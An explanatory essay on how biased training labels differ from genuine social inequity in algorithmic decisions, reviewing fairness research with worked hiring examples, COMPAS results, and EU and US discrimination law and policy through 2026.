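Equal selection is only one of the rules an employer might adopt. In *Social Bias Meets Data Bias*, Liao and Naghizadeh (2022) worked out mathematically which rules still hold when the training data are wrong. In their model, a firm accepts everyone whose score is above a threshold, which can differ between groups. The firm chooses the most profitable thresholds that satisfy the rule in its own data, but these may not satisfy the rule when checked against correct data.

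If good workers in the disadvantaged group get wrong labels at random, as in world M, demographic parity still holds because it ignores the labels. Equality of opportunity also holds because it compares only qualified people. A rule that equalises false positive rates fails, and equalised odds generally fails too because it also requires those rates to be equal.

Suppose that in both groups 80 per cent of good workers and 20 per cent of unsuitable ones have a diploma, and that the employer hires everyone with a diploma. This treats equally able people in the two groups alike. In world M, the managers marked down 200 of B's good workers whether or not they had diplomas, so 80 per cent of the 300 still rated good, or 240, have diplomas. But the 700 people rated poor now include 200 good workers, and 260 of the 700 have diplomas (160 good workers and 100 unsuitable ones). The ratings therefore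 make it look as if the employer wrongly hires 37 per cent of the unsuitable people in group B, against 20 per cent in group A.

If an employer believed these figures, it could equalise the false positive rates by turning away 46 per cent of the diploma holders in B. A good worker from B would then have a 43 per cent chance of a job, compared with 80 per cent for a good worker from A, so the rule would make a fair process unfair. In world I, however, the same records would be correct. The employer would be hiring 37 per cent of B's unsuitable applicants, and the rule would equalise the actual false positive rates.

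If managers give undeserved good ratings to unsuitable people in group A, demographic parity and equal false positive rates still hold, but equality of opportunity generally does not. If the labels are right but a test understates group B's scores, all three rules can fail. Equality of opportunity still holds if the test understates only unqualified people's scores, and equal false positive rates still hold if it understates only qualified people's scores.

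A firm can still satisfy a fairness rule while its decisions get worse. Liao and Naghizadeh prove that when the labels understate the disadvantaged group's qualifications, a firm that follows demographic parity or equality of opportunity raises its thresholds for *both* groups, so it selects fewer people than it should.

They also tested the rules on American credit scores, treating the recorded repayment rates as the truth and then understating those of black borrowers by increasing amounts. Demographic parity and equality of opportunity continued to hold. Under the rule for false positives, the gap between the groups grew from less than 1 percentage point to about 4. But a lender with no fairness rule refused every black applicant, even at fairly low levels of bias. For example, if a lender requires an 80 per cent chance of repayment and its records miss a quarter of a group's repayments,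 even someone who is certain to repay will score only 75 per cent and be refused. When labels are this biased, a crude fairness rule can be much better than none.

### When people are missing instead of mislabelled

In *How to be fair?*, Favier, Calders and colleagues (2024) compare wrong labels with selection bias, where some people are missing from the data. They assume a fair world behind the data and judge a method by how well a model trained on the distorted data would perform in that world. In the version most relevant here, the groups in the fair world have equal base rates.

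Suppose again that each group has 500 good workers among 1,000, and that diplomas are distributed as before. This time the ratings are right, but 250 of B's good workers are missing from the records, perhaps because a prejudiced manager drove them out. Of the 750 people left on record in B, 300 have diplomas, of whom 200 are good workers and 100 are unsuitable. Hiring everyone with a diploma still treats the groups alike, but on these records it selects 50 per cent of A and only 40 per cent of B.

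A developer who insists on equal rates in the data will therefore also select one in six of the people in B without diplomas. No one is missing from the real applicants in B, so the rule will hire 58 per cent of them, compared with 50 per cent of equally able applicants from A. Favier and colleagues prove that this overcorrection is a general risk. If people are missing in a way that disadvantages only one group, even the correct model will show a gap on the sample, unless the features carry no information about the outcome. Wrong labels do not have this effect, because they leave everyone's features in the data.

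The proof explains the results of an earlier experiment in *Unlocking Fairness* (Wick et al., 2019). Several fairness methods worked when the experimenters had changed labels in the data but overcorrected when the experimenters had removed people from it. One method worked in both cases because it measured the gap between groups on a separate, representative sample. That sample needed no labels, so an employer could use a list of all applicants without testing any of them.

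A method that suits the source of the bias can still perform poorly. Favier and colleagues also ran an experiment on artificial data. The best method for wrong labels was adversarial debiasing, which trains a model to predict the outcome while making it hard for a second model to guess a person's group from the predictions. It did much worse when people were missing from the data. Another method, reweighing, gives some records more weight so that favourable labels become equally common in each group. In theory it suits certain kinds of selection bias, but it performed disappointingly even on selection bias. The researchers suspected that the type of model they had used was the cause, but they were not sure.

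The framework can also be used to rule out some corrections. If managers mark down 40 per cent of B's good workers at random and never give undeserved good ratings, then no kind of applicant from B can get good ratings more than 60 per cent of the time. If the records show a kind that gets them 90 per cent of the time, dividing by 0.6 gives a probability of 150 per cent, which is impossible, so the assumed correction must be wrong.

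They apply a similar check to an invented dataset in which 45 of 63 men and 10 of 37 women have the favourable label. Every man with a doctorate has the label and no man with only a bachelor's degree does, so random errors cannot have affected the men's labels. Among women, those with doctorates have the highest share of favourable labels, at two thirds. Random errors can therefore have denied the label to at most a third of qualified women, so at most 15 of the 37 women (41 per cent) are qualified, compared with 71 per cent of the men. If the sample is large enough to trust these shares, random mislabelling of equally qualified groups could not have produced the data. But managers whose errors depend on a person's degree could have, so the check cannot establish that the labels are right.

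More generally, experimenters who use artificial data usually start with equal groups and then damage the labels, which gives a built-in advantage to any method that makes the groups equal again. Baumann and colleagues' simulator also treats both sources of biased labels alike, as Adriaensen and colleagues noted, so experiments with it cannot show that demographic parity suits one source better than the other.

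The outcome that experimenters use for scoring also affects which methods seem to succeed. If they scored methods in world I against the outcomes of a fair world, they would count the 200 people who missed out on training as good workers, which makes sense only if the employer is choosing trainees.

### A test on real hiring decisions

*The Illusion of Fairness* (Sariola, Button and colleagues, 2025) used labels that reflected real employers' bias. The data came from a hiring audit in which Neumark, Burn and Button sent 40,208 invented CVs to 13,371 job openings in 11 American cities, for entry-level posts in sales, administration, cleaning and security. As in other hiring audits, the CVs were comparable by design. Employers called back 19 per cent of applicants aged about 30 but only 14 per cent of those aged about 50 or 65.

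The researchers trained models to predict callbacks and, for each model, selected the 16 per cent of applicants with the highest scores for a callback. They measured discrimination as the false positive rate for younger applicants minus the rate for older ones. A positive figure means the model favours younger applicants.

They first tried a common remedy, randomly deleting older applicants without callbacks until the training data showed equal callback rates. This does not correct any label. In world M, deleting 400 of the 700 people in B with poor ratings would leave 300 good ratings among 600 people, the same share as in A, but about 86 misjudged good workers would still have poor ratings in the data.

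To find labels that age had probably influenced, the researchers estimated how much being young raised each applicant's chance of a callback. They used these estimates to withdraw callbacks from some younger applicants and give them to some older ones until the two groups' callback rates were equal. The table shows the results for a random forest, a model that combines many decision trees.

| Training data | Labels used for testing | Gap in false positive rates |
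|---|---|---|
| Original | Original | 3.8 points |
| Some older applicants deleted | Original | −3.1 points |
| Some older applicants deleted | Repaired | 4.2 points |
| Repaired labels | Repaired | 1.7 points |

Deleting records seemed to have produced a slight preference for older applicants when the model was tested against the employers' decisions, but it still favoured younger ones when tested against the repaired labels. With a neural network, the gap on the repaired labels was 9.5 points. When the researchers doubled the original discrimination in the data, the random forest's gap was −3.8 points on the biased labels and 13.3 on the repaired ones.

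The repaired labels are only estimates, since nobody knows which applicants deserved a callback. The last row is also a favourable test of the repair method, because the same method produced the labels for both training and testing. The printed algorithm gives callbacks to the older applicants whom age seems to have harmed least, although the researchers' explanation implies that it should choose those harmed most. This may be a misprint, but it is a reason not to rely on the exact figures.

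The repair is justified here because the audit made the two groups equal, but the groups in ordinary hiring records may not be equal. An employer in world I that changed labels until the groups matched would make the same mistake as the employer that changed 200 correct ratings.

### Whether fairness costs accuracy

In *The Fairness-Accuracy Tradeoff Myth in AI*, Cofone (2025) argues that there is no general trade-off between fairness and accuracy, because a model's accuracy is always measured against some label, which may be biased. Many people assume that a fairer model must be less accurate, and he finds versions of this claim in a Google paper on AI regulation, a call for proposals from the American defence research agency DARPA, and academic work in several fields.

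The earlier certificate example shows how a measured loss can be illusory. Suppose 500 applicants in each group have a certificate. In the past, managers rated every certificate holder in A as good, but only 60 per cent of those in B, and nobody without a certificate. A model trained on these ratings ranks holders from A above those from B. With 800 places to fill, it selects all 500 holders from A and 300 from B. Under demographic parity, it would select 400 from each group.

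| Hires | Good according to ratings | Actually good, world M | Actually good, world I |
|---|---|---|---|
| 500 from A, 300 from B | 680 | 800 | 680 |
| 400 from A, 400 from B | 640 | 800 | 640 |

According to the ratings, the employer hires 40 fewer good workers under parity. In world M, every certificate holder can do the job and the managers misjudged 40 per cent of those in B, so the employer loses no good workers. In world I, the colleges open to B taught 40 per cent of their students too badly for them to do the job, so the employer does lose 40. The employer would have the same data and measure the same loss in both worlds.

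Usually only part of the measured loss will be illusory. When the employer had only ratings, equal hiring seemed to lose it 100 good workers, but in world M it really lost 71. Biased labels can also hide a benefit. If that employer had 1,000 places, it would have to hire 200 people with poor ratings. Choosing them at random from both groups would give it about 833 good workers in world M. Hiring 500 from each group would give it 857, because all the misjudged workers are in B. Judged by the ratings, both methods would give it 800. Liao and Naghizadeh found the same effect in data on income and credit. After they biased the training labels, models with a fairness rule were sometimes more accurate on the true labels than models without one.

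Even when the labels are right, fairness does not always reduce accuracy. With 600 places in world I, the employer could hire 300 good workers from each group. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai cite a related argument by Emily Black and colleagues, who say that a problem almost always has several equally accurate models, some with smaller disparities than others. But with 800 places in world I, the employer could not hire 400 people from each group without turning away 100 good workers.

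Cofone also argues, less convincingly, that fairness cannot conflict with accuracy under definitions such as equalised odds, because those definitions refer to accuracy. But equalised odds requires only that error rates be equal across groups, however high they are, so an employer that tossed a coin for every applicant would satisfy it.

Sometimes the measured loss of accuracy is a poor guide to the outcome that matters. Cofone and Khern-am-nuai describe an earlier study of American mortgage applications, by Zou and Khern-am-nuai, in which a fairness method raised the number of approved black applicants from 4,722 to 12,494. Accuracy fell by about 15 percentage points for black applicants and 2 for everyone else. The labels were lenders' past decisions on loans, so the lower accuracy means the model disagreed with those lenders more often. It does not show how many of the 7,772 additional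 borrowers would have repaid, which would determine the cost to the bank and whether the loans helped or harmed the borrowers.

### How far the argument reaches in criminal justice

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai apply this reasoning to COMPAS. They trained their own models on the data that ProPublica published and compared the predictions with two years of rearrest records for 1,244 people. Demographic parity reduced the number of correct predictions from 923 to 820. They argue that society need not regard this as a loss, because police arrest black people more readily than white people, so a model that is less accurate about rearrest may still predict reoffending better.

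That is possible in principle, but the predictions themselves make it a poor defence of this particular model.

| | No fairness rule | Demographic parity |
|---|---|---|
| Black people predicted to be low-risk | 403 of 621 | 607 of 621 |
| Others predicted to be low-risk | 541 of 623 | 614 of 623 |
| Rearrested people predicted to be high-risk | 210 of 441 | 20 of 441 |
| Correct predictions | 923 of 1,244 | 820 of 1,244 |

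The model made the groups equal by classifying almost everyone as low-risk. A court could have made 803 correct predictions without a model by assuming that nobody would be rearrested. Bias against black people also does not explain why correct predictions for everyone else fell from 472 to 451, though the others include Hispanic people, whose arrests may be biased too.

The fairness rule wrongly classified 61 fewer black people as high-risk, but it also classified 143 more as low-risk who were later rearrested. If both kinds of error count equally, the rule breaks even only if at least 41 of those 143 had not really reoffended. Unequal policing does not necessarily mean that so many arrests were mistaken. If police catch a larger share of black offenders than of white ones, the arrests of black people may be correct while more offences by white people go unrecorded. In that case, more of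 the 614 other people classified as low-risk would have reoffended, and the model would be even less accurate than it seems.

The argument is stronger if courts want to predict violent crime, as Cofone and Khern-am-nuai assume, because people can be rearrested for much less serious offences. Many of the 143 might then count as correct predictions. But few people are rearrested for violence, so accuracy would be a bad way to compare the models, because a court that classified everyone as low-risk would also seem very accurate.

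Their results for equalised odds support them better. In a separate comparison, the number of correct predictions fell only from 952 to 944, a loss so small that a slight bias in the arrest records could account for it. Among people who were not rearrested, the share wrongly classified as high-risk fell from 27 to 8 per cent for black people and from 10 to 3 per cent for others. But among people who were rearrested, the share the model missed rose from 24 to 51 per cent for black people and from 50 to 72 per cent for others. The total number of correct predictions does not show whether this is an improvement, because that depends on how one weighs wrongful detention against further crime.

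The article's largest estimate of the apparent loss of accuracy is a 31 per cent fall for black people under demographic parity, but its appendix suggests that this figure measures agreement with COMPAS's own scores. Measured against rearrest, accuracy for black people fell from 73 to 59 per cent.

Cofone and Khern-am-nuai accept that a fairness rule could correct too much or too little. They say the rule does not reduce public safety if the correction is no larger than the bias in arrests. In this sample, police rearrested 42 per cent of black people and 29 per cent of the others. Demographic parity treats the whole 13-point difference as bias. If half of it reflects a real difference in crime caused by poverty and segregation, the rule corrects twice as much as it should.

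## How does the law treat each source?

Discrimination law in Europe and the United States contains two main prohibitions. Direct discrimination, which American lawyers call disparate treatment, means treating someone worse because of a protected characteristic such as sex or race. Indirect discrimination, or disparate impact, means using a rule that mentions no such characteristic but puts one group at a disadvantage without sufficient justification. Neither prohibition refers to measurement bias or social inequity, but the source of a disparity affects whether a decision-maker can justify the rule and which corrections the law allows.

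Suppose the employer hires everyone with a good rating, which is 50 per cent of group A and 30 per cent of group B. American agencies have long treated a selection rate below four fifths of the highest group's rate as a sign of disparate impact, and B's rate is three fifths of A's. The ratio is the same in world M, where the ratings are biased, and in world I, where they are correct. The law treats the two worlds differently only when the employer has to explain why it relies on the ratings.

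### Justifying a disparity in Europe

Under EU law, an employer can justify an indirectly discriminatory rule if it pursues a legitimate aim by proportionate means. In world I, the employer has a good case because it needs people who can do the job and the ratings identify them correctly. In *The Neutrality Fallacy*, Weerts, Xenidis and colleagues (2024) point out that differences in education could justify a selection procedure even if past discrimination helped cause them. Similarly, the Court of Justice of the EU held in *Bilka-Kaufhaus* (1986) that an employer did not have to design its pension scheme around the family responsibilities that kept women from qualifying.

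A decision based on accurate data can still be unlawful. Basing a new employee's pay on her last salary could be indirect discrimination in an industry that underpays women, and a 2023 EU directive forbids employers from asking applicants about their pay history. In *Test-Achats* (2011), the Court ruled that insurers could not use sex as a stand-in for life expectancy or driving behaviour when setting premiums. Weerts and colleagues cite the case to show that raising or lowering a group's scores can be unlawful even if it makes the scores more accurate.

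The employer in world M has a weaker justification, because its ratings are a poor way to find the good workers in group B. Weerts and colleagues go further and argue that if a prejudiced recruiter's decisions are discriminatory, a model that reproduces them is too. They cite an Advocate General, one of the Court's legal advisers, who said that the Court treats a measure based on stereotypes about a group as an indication of direct discrimination. If the model did discriminate directly, the employer could defend it only under the few specific exceptions in EU law.

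### When a correction counts as positive action

Positive action is the European term for measures that help historically disadvantaged groups, from outreach and training to quotas. EU law permits member states to adopt such measures but does not require them, with a few exceptions such as adjustments for disabled workers. The Court has been fairly relaxed about outreach and training but strict about preferences in selection.

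Three cases set the limits. In *Kalanke* (1995), a man and a woman were equally qualified for a post as section manager, and the employer chose the woman because women were under-represented at that pay level. The Court ruled against the employer because its policy gave women "absolute and unconditional priority". In *Marschall* (1997), the Court accepted a similar policy with a saving clause, which allowed the employer to choose a man for reasons specific to him. In *Abrahamsson* (2000), the Court rejected a university policy that allowed the appointment of a sufficiently qualified woman over a better-qualified man.

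Many algorithmic remedies would fail these tests. If base rates differ, a model can satisfy demographic parity or equalised odds only by treating some people with the same prospects differently, which Weerts and colleagues compare to a hidden quota. In the two-score example, 100 jobs went to people from group B with a score of 0.2 under demographic parity, ahead of people from group A with a score of 0.8. This preference goes well beyond the policy in *Abrahamsson*.

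Weerts and colleagues think a tie-breaker might be lawful. An employer could treat scores within, say, 0.05 of each other as equal and prefer the under-represented group within that range, as long as someone reviews each case and can overrule the preference. Even then, judges would have to decide whether a woman who scores 0.90 and a man who scores 0.92 are equally qualified, and such exact-looking scores make it hard to see how uncertain the predictions are.

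According to Weerts and colleagues, correcting measurement bias avoids discrimination rather than granting a preference. In world M, an employer that raises a group B applicant's score from 48 to 80 per cent gives her no preference, because 80 per cent was her real chance of being good. In world I, the same increase would put her ahead of better-qualified people.

Whether the correction is lawful therefore depends on facts that cannot be established from the records. Weerts and colleagues say a developer needs convincing empirical assumptions. For example, published research on unequal access to care could support the claim that cost understates some patients' needs. They also warn that using demographic parity to correct a biased label can become positive action if part of the gap is real, so they prefer a better label or an explicit model of the errors.

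A Dutch case shows how hard it can be to classify a correction. The developers of Breeze, a dating app, asked the Netherlands Institute for Human Rights whether they could adjust their algorithm to recommend dark-skinned and non-Dutch users as often as everyone else. In 2023 the Institute, whose judgments are not binding, answered that this would not be preferential treatment and that Breeze had to take measures. Weerts and colleagues discuss the case as one of unequal accuracy, because the algorithm could amplify users' preferences and estimate the disadvantaged users' chances of a match less accurately.

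But whether users' past choices are a biased label depends on what Breeze wants to predict. They may be an accurate label for whom users will accept, even where racial prejudice influenced them, but they are a biased label for who would get on well together. Equal recommendation rates could also go further than accuracy requires. The ruling therefore supports the view that some corrections are mandatory, but it does not clearly separate correcting a measurement from correcting for society's prejudices.

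Weerts and colleagues come to doubt the line between avoiding discrimination and positive action. They argue that it depends on which version of social reality one takes as the baseline, and that choosing the present one is not neutral. They propose a positive duty to prevent algorithmic discrimination, under which developers would have to justify using any label associated with a protected characteristic. This duty is appealing because developers would have to defend a label before anyone had proved it biased. But the doubt about the line weakens their earlier argument. If courts cannot draw it, they have less reason to exempt corrections of measurement bias from the strict rules.

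### Measures that preserve or transform bias

*Bias Preservation in Machine Learning* (2021), by Sandra Wachter, Brent Mittelstadt and Chris Russell, classifies fairness measures by how they treat existing inequality. A measure is "bias preserving" if a model that reproduced every label would always satisfy it. Equalised odds is an example, as the audit in world M showed. Demographic parity is "bias transforming", because a model that reproduced every label would violate it if the labels were unequal.

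"Bias Preservation in Machine Learning" argues that EU discrimination law aims at substantive equality, which means reducing existing disadvantages as well as treating people alike. It concludes that anyone who uses a bias-preserving measure for decisions about jobs or loans should have to justify accepting the status quo. The paper recommends conditional demographic disparity instead. Among people who are alike in some relevant respect, this measure compares a group's share of those rejected with its share of those accepted.

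This is a useful warning to anyone who takes a good result on equalised odds as proof of fairness, but the categories do not separate the two sources. Copying the labels preserves the managers' prejudice in world M and the effects of missing training in world I. If the employer in world M replaced the ratings with the results of fair trials, equalised odds would no longer preserve any prejudice. It would still count as bias preserving, because the category depends on how a measure relates to the labels, regardless of how accurate they are.

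"Transforming" is also too strong a word, because demographic parity changes who gets a job without training anybody and, as the lending simulations showed, can leave the people it selects worse off. In world I, enforcing equal selection rates may even be the kind of automatic preference that the Court rejected in *Kalanke*, so an employer that took the advice too literally could break the law.

Wachter and her co-authors can reply that using a measure to detect a disparity does not oblige anyone to eliminate it. Conditional demographic disparity is well suited to detecting disparities, but its result depends on which factors are held constant. If the employer in world I compares only people with the same training, the gap disappears. Someone still has to decide whether training is a legitimate reason for the difference or part of the injustice.

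### What the AI Act requires of training data

The EU's AI Act adds duties for developers of high-risk systems, including many used in hiring, credit scoring and law enforcement. Article 10 requires their training data to be relevant, sufficiently representative and, as far as possible, free of errors and complete for the intended purpose. Developers must also look for biases likely to harm fundamental rights or lead to discrimination that EU law prohibits, and take appropriate measures against them.

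The requirements on errors and representativeness mainly address measurement bias and people missing from the data. The employer's files in world I would satisfy them. The duty to look for bias is broader, because accurate data can also lead to unlawful discrimination. According to the Act's recitals, historical data can perpetuate existing discrimination. The wording therefore covers both sources, but not equally. If discrimination law lets the employer justify its selections, Article 10 probably does not require it to change them.

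A less noticed clause requires developers to state their assumptions about what the data are supposed to measure and represent, which could be especially useful against measurement bias. The maker of the hospital algorithm would have had to state whether its cost figures were meant to represent spending or medical need. The Act also allows developers, under strict conditions, to process sensitive data such as ethnicity when they need it to detect and correct bias.

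It remains unclear how much checking is enough. *Underrepresentation, Label Bias, and Proxies* criticizes the rules for asking for efforts to detect and reduce bias without defining the method. According to The National Law Review's *EU Digital Omnibus on AI Enters Into Force* (2026), an amendment in force since 27 July 2026 postponed the Act's high-risk duties. They now apply from 2 December 2027 for uses listed in the Act, such as hiring and credit, and from 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices.

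### Business necessity in the United States

Title VII of the Civil Rights Act of 1964 forbids employment discrimination, and the Supreme Court interpreted it to cover disparate impact in *Griggs v. Duke Power Co.* (1971). Duke Power required a high-school diploma or a pass in an intelligence test. Both requirements excluded more black workers than white ones, and neither was significantly related to doing the job well. The Court noted that the black workers had received an inferior education in segregated schools, but the company lost because its requirements did not predict good work. If they had, the injustice in the schools would probably not have been enough to make the requirements unlawful.

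Congress wrote disparate impact into Title VII in 1991. A claim has three steps:

1. The worker shows that a particular practice causes a disparate impact.
2. The employer shows that the practice is "job related" and "consistent with business necessity".
3. If the employer succeeds, the worker can still win by showing that it refuses to adopt an equally effective practice with less impact.

A predictor that is valid but reflects injustice generally passes the second step. In *Big Data's Disparate Impact* (2016), Solon Barocas and Andrew Selbst argued that this makes the law a weak protection against machine learning, which searches for the correlations that employers need for their defence. In world I, the applicants' best hope is the third step, where they would need to find another model that selects equally good workers with a smaller gap between the groups. Such a model may not exist.

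The employer in world M might pass the second step. A model trained on the ratings would predict the ratings well, and the employer could offer this as evidence. The Supreme Court distrusted such evidence in *Albemarle Paper Co. v. Moody* (1975), where it criticised a study that compared test scores with supervisors' subjective rankings, because nobody could tell what the supervisors had been judging. But the ratings in world M would look valid even in a study based on fair trials, because they strongly predict ability overall despite being badly biased against one group. All 800 workers with good ratings can do the job, compared with only 200 of the 1,200 with poor ratings.

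The misjudged workers would then have to rely on the third step too. They could propose a work test, which would identify them and remove the gap between the groups. They would have to show that the test served the employer equally well, and courts consider its cost.

American law also limits how an employer may correct its scores. The 1991 amendments forbid employers to adjust employment test results, or use different cut-offs, based on race or sex, with no exception for tests that underrate one group. If a court regards the model as a test, recalibrating group B's scores separately may therefore be unlawful even in world M. Retraining the model on a better label is legally safer because the employer then applies the same scoring rule to everyone.

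In *Ricci v. DeStefano* (2009), the Supreme Court made it risky to act on suspicion of bias alone. The city of New Haven had discarded the results of a promotion exam for firefighters because white candidates did better. The Court held that this was disparate treatment, because the city lacked a strong basis in evidence that it would otherwise lose a disparate-impact case. An employer that suspects its ratings are biased should look for evidence before it discards results because of their racial pattern.

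### Race-conscious remedies after the 2023 ruling

In *Students for Fair Admissions v. Harvard* (2023), the Supreme Court ruled against race-conscious admissions at Harvard and the University of North Carolina. The trade publication HR Dive (2026) notes that the ruling applied to higher education but that lawyers expected a chilling effect in workplaces. The ruling did not overrule the older decisions that let private employers adopt limited affirmative action plans.

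The ruling affects the two sources differently. It recognises a government interest in remedying "specific, identified instances of past discrimination" that broke the law, but not in remedying the effects of discrimination across society. If the employer in world M were a public body, it could at least point to its own managers' conduct. In world I, the injustice happened in schools and training schemes that the employer may not have run, so a racial preference would be very hard to defend. Universities may still consider what an applicant writes about how race has affected his or her life, including experiences of injustice, but they may not give a preference to everyone in a racial group.

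The Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC), the federal agency that enforces Title VII, used to give employers more freedom to consider race and sex. *EEOC Rescinds Affirmative Action Guidelines* (2026), a summary by the law firm Venable, explains that guidelines from 1979 described when employers could do so to address disparate impact, the effects of past discrimination, or artificially limited pools of applicants. The EEOC even told employers to consider discrimination "by other persons or institutions", which is how social inequity usually reaches an employer. It withdrew the guidelines in July 2026.

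### The federal retreat from disparate impact

That withdrawal was part of a wider change in policy. In an executive order on 23 April 2025, President Trump told federal agencies to give low priority to enforcing disparate-impact rules. He also revoked presidential approval of the Justice Department regulations that applied disparate impact to recipients of federal money under Title VI of the Civil Rights Act. According to the Harvard Environmental & Energy Law Program's tracker, the Justice Department rescinded the relevant parts of those regulations on 10 December 2025, and the transport, interior, commerce and agriculture departments also rescinded theirs. The Education Department followed in July 2026, as ABC News reported in *Education Department rescinds disparate impact rule* (2026).

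In employment, the EEOC told its field offices in September 2025 to close all investigations based on disparate impact by the end of that month. The law firm Seyfarth, in *EEOC-Initiated Litigation* (2026), reports that workers whose charges rested only on disparate impact received letters allowing them to sue on their own. One of them, a former Amazon delivery driver, sued the EEOC for dropping her case.

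The Justice Department's Office of Legal Counsel, which advises the executive branch, set out the legal theory behind this policy on 9 June 2026. Its opinion, *Constitutionality of Disparate-Impact Liability Under Title VII*, argues that the EEOC's guidelines are unconstitutional because they press employers to choose people by race to avoid lawsuits. The opinion would limit liability to practices that suggest a significant likelihood of intentional discrimination.

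The opinion reinterprets all three steps of a claim. Workers must show that the practice itself, rather than "external factors", caused the disparity. Employers need only show that the practice is rational, convenient or helpful for a valid business purpose, and aptitude tests, background checks and SAT scores count as job-related unless someone proves otherwise. Any alternative must work just as well, and reasonable doubt about its cost or effectiveness defeats the claim.

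In world I, the employer could then blame the lack of training for the disparity and win at the first step, although the disparity in *Griggs* also began in the schools. In world M, the ratings predict good work strongly enough that they would easily count as rational. Workers could still allege that prejudiced managers had deliberately marked them down, and could support the claim with statistics, which the opinion accepts as evidence of intent. But a label like the hospital's cost figures, which nobody chose in order to harm black patients, would be almost impossible to challenge on this theory.

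The National Women's Law Center, an advocacy group, replies in *OLC EEOC Opinion Explainer* (2026) that disparate-impact liability has led employers to examine their selection criteria more rigorously. The two-world example suggests that each side is right about a different case. In world M, the employer can reduce the disparity by finding a better label, without choosing anyone by race. In world I, the employer may have no way to equalise selection rates except by racial preference. But the ordinary business-necessity defence already protects the employer in world I, so the danger of quotas is a weaker reason for changing the test than the Office of Legal Counsel suggests.

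The law firm Jackson Walker explains in *Disparate Impact Under Fire* that the opinion does not change the statute or bind the courts. Another firm, Ogletree Deakins, notes that private plaintiffs and state agencies can still enforce Title VII's disparate-impact provisions. The EEOC has nevertheless continued to withdraw its guidance, voting on 28 October 2026 to rescind its 2012 guidance on arrest and conviction records. These records can combine measurement bias and social inequity. The agency has also sent the White House a proposal to rescind its 1978 guidelines on selection procedures for review, according to Law360's *EEOC Poised To Withdraw Disparate Impact Guidance*.

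Other fields depend more on the agencies. Under Title VI, private plaintiffs have been unable to sue over disparate impact since the Supreme Court decided *Alexander v. Sandoval* (2001), so when a department repeals its disparate-impact rules, hardly anyone is left to enforce that standard. In lending, the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau issued a rule removing the disparate-impact test from its credit regulations, effective 21 July 2026, as the law firm Cooley reports in *CFPB Finalizes Significant Changes to Regulation B*. Courts could still read the credit statute differently, because they no longer have to defer to an agency's interpretation. In housing, the Supreme Court accepted disparate-impact claims in 2015, and the housing department, HUD (2026), has proposed removing its own rules and leaving the matter to the courts.

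### What state law adds

States can enforce their own discrimination laws whatever the federal agencies do. In September 2026, fourteen state attorneys general issued guidance confirming that civil rights protections in housing, lending, employment, education and health care remain enforceable, according to the National Fair Housing Alliance (NFHA). The executive order of April 2025 had already directed the US attorney general to examine whether federal law overrides state disparate-impact laws.

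Some states regulate algorithms directly. Since October 2025, California's employment regulations have covered automated decision systems and made an employer's testing for bias relevant evidence in a discrimination case. Since January 2026, Illinois has prohibited employers from using AI that has the effect of discriminating against a protected group, or from using ZIP codes as a proxy for one. Because the Illinois law covers discriminatory effects, workers do not have to prove that anyone intended to discriminate.

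States can act against lenders for using a predictor that may be accurate. In July 2025, the Massachusetts attorney general announced a $2.5 million settlement with Earnest, a student lender. She alleged that Earnest's model used the average default rate at an applicant's college and that this put black and Hispanic applicants at a disadvantage. A college's default rate can be correctly recorded and help predict repayment, but it can also reflect its students' family wealth and the discrimination they face at work. Because the case settled, no court decided whether the rate's predictive value justified using it.
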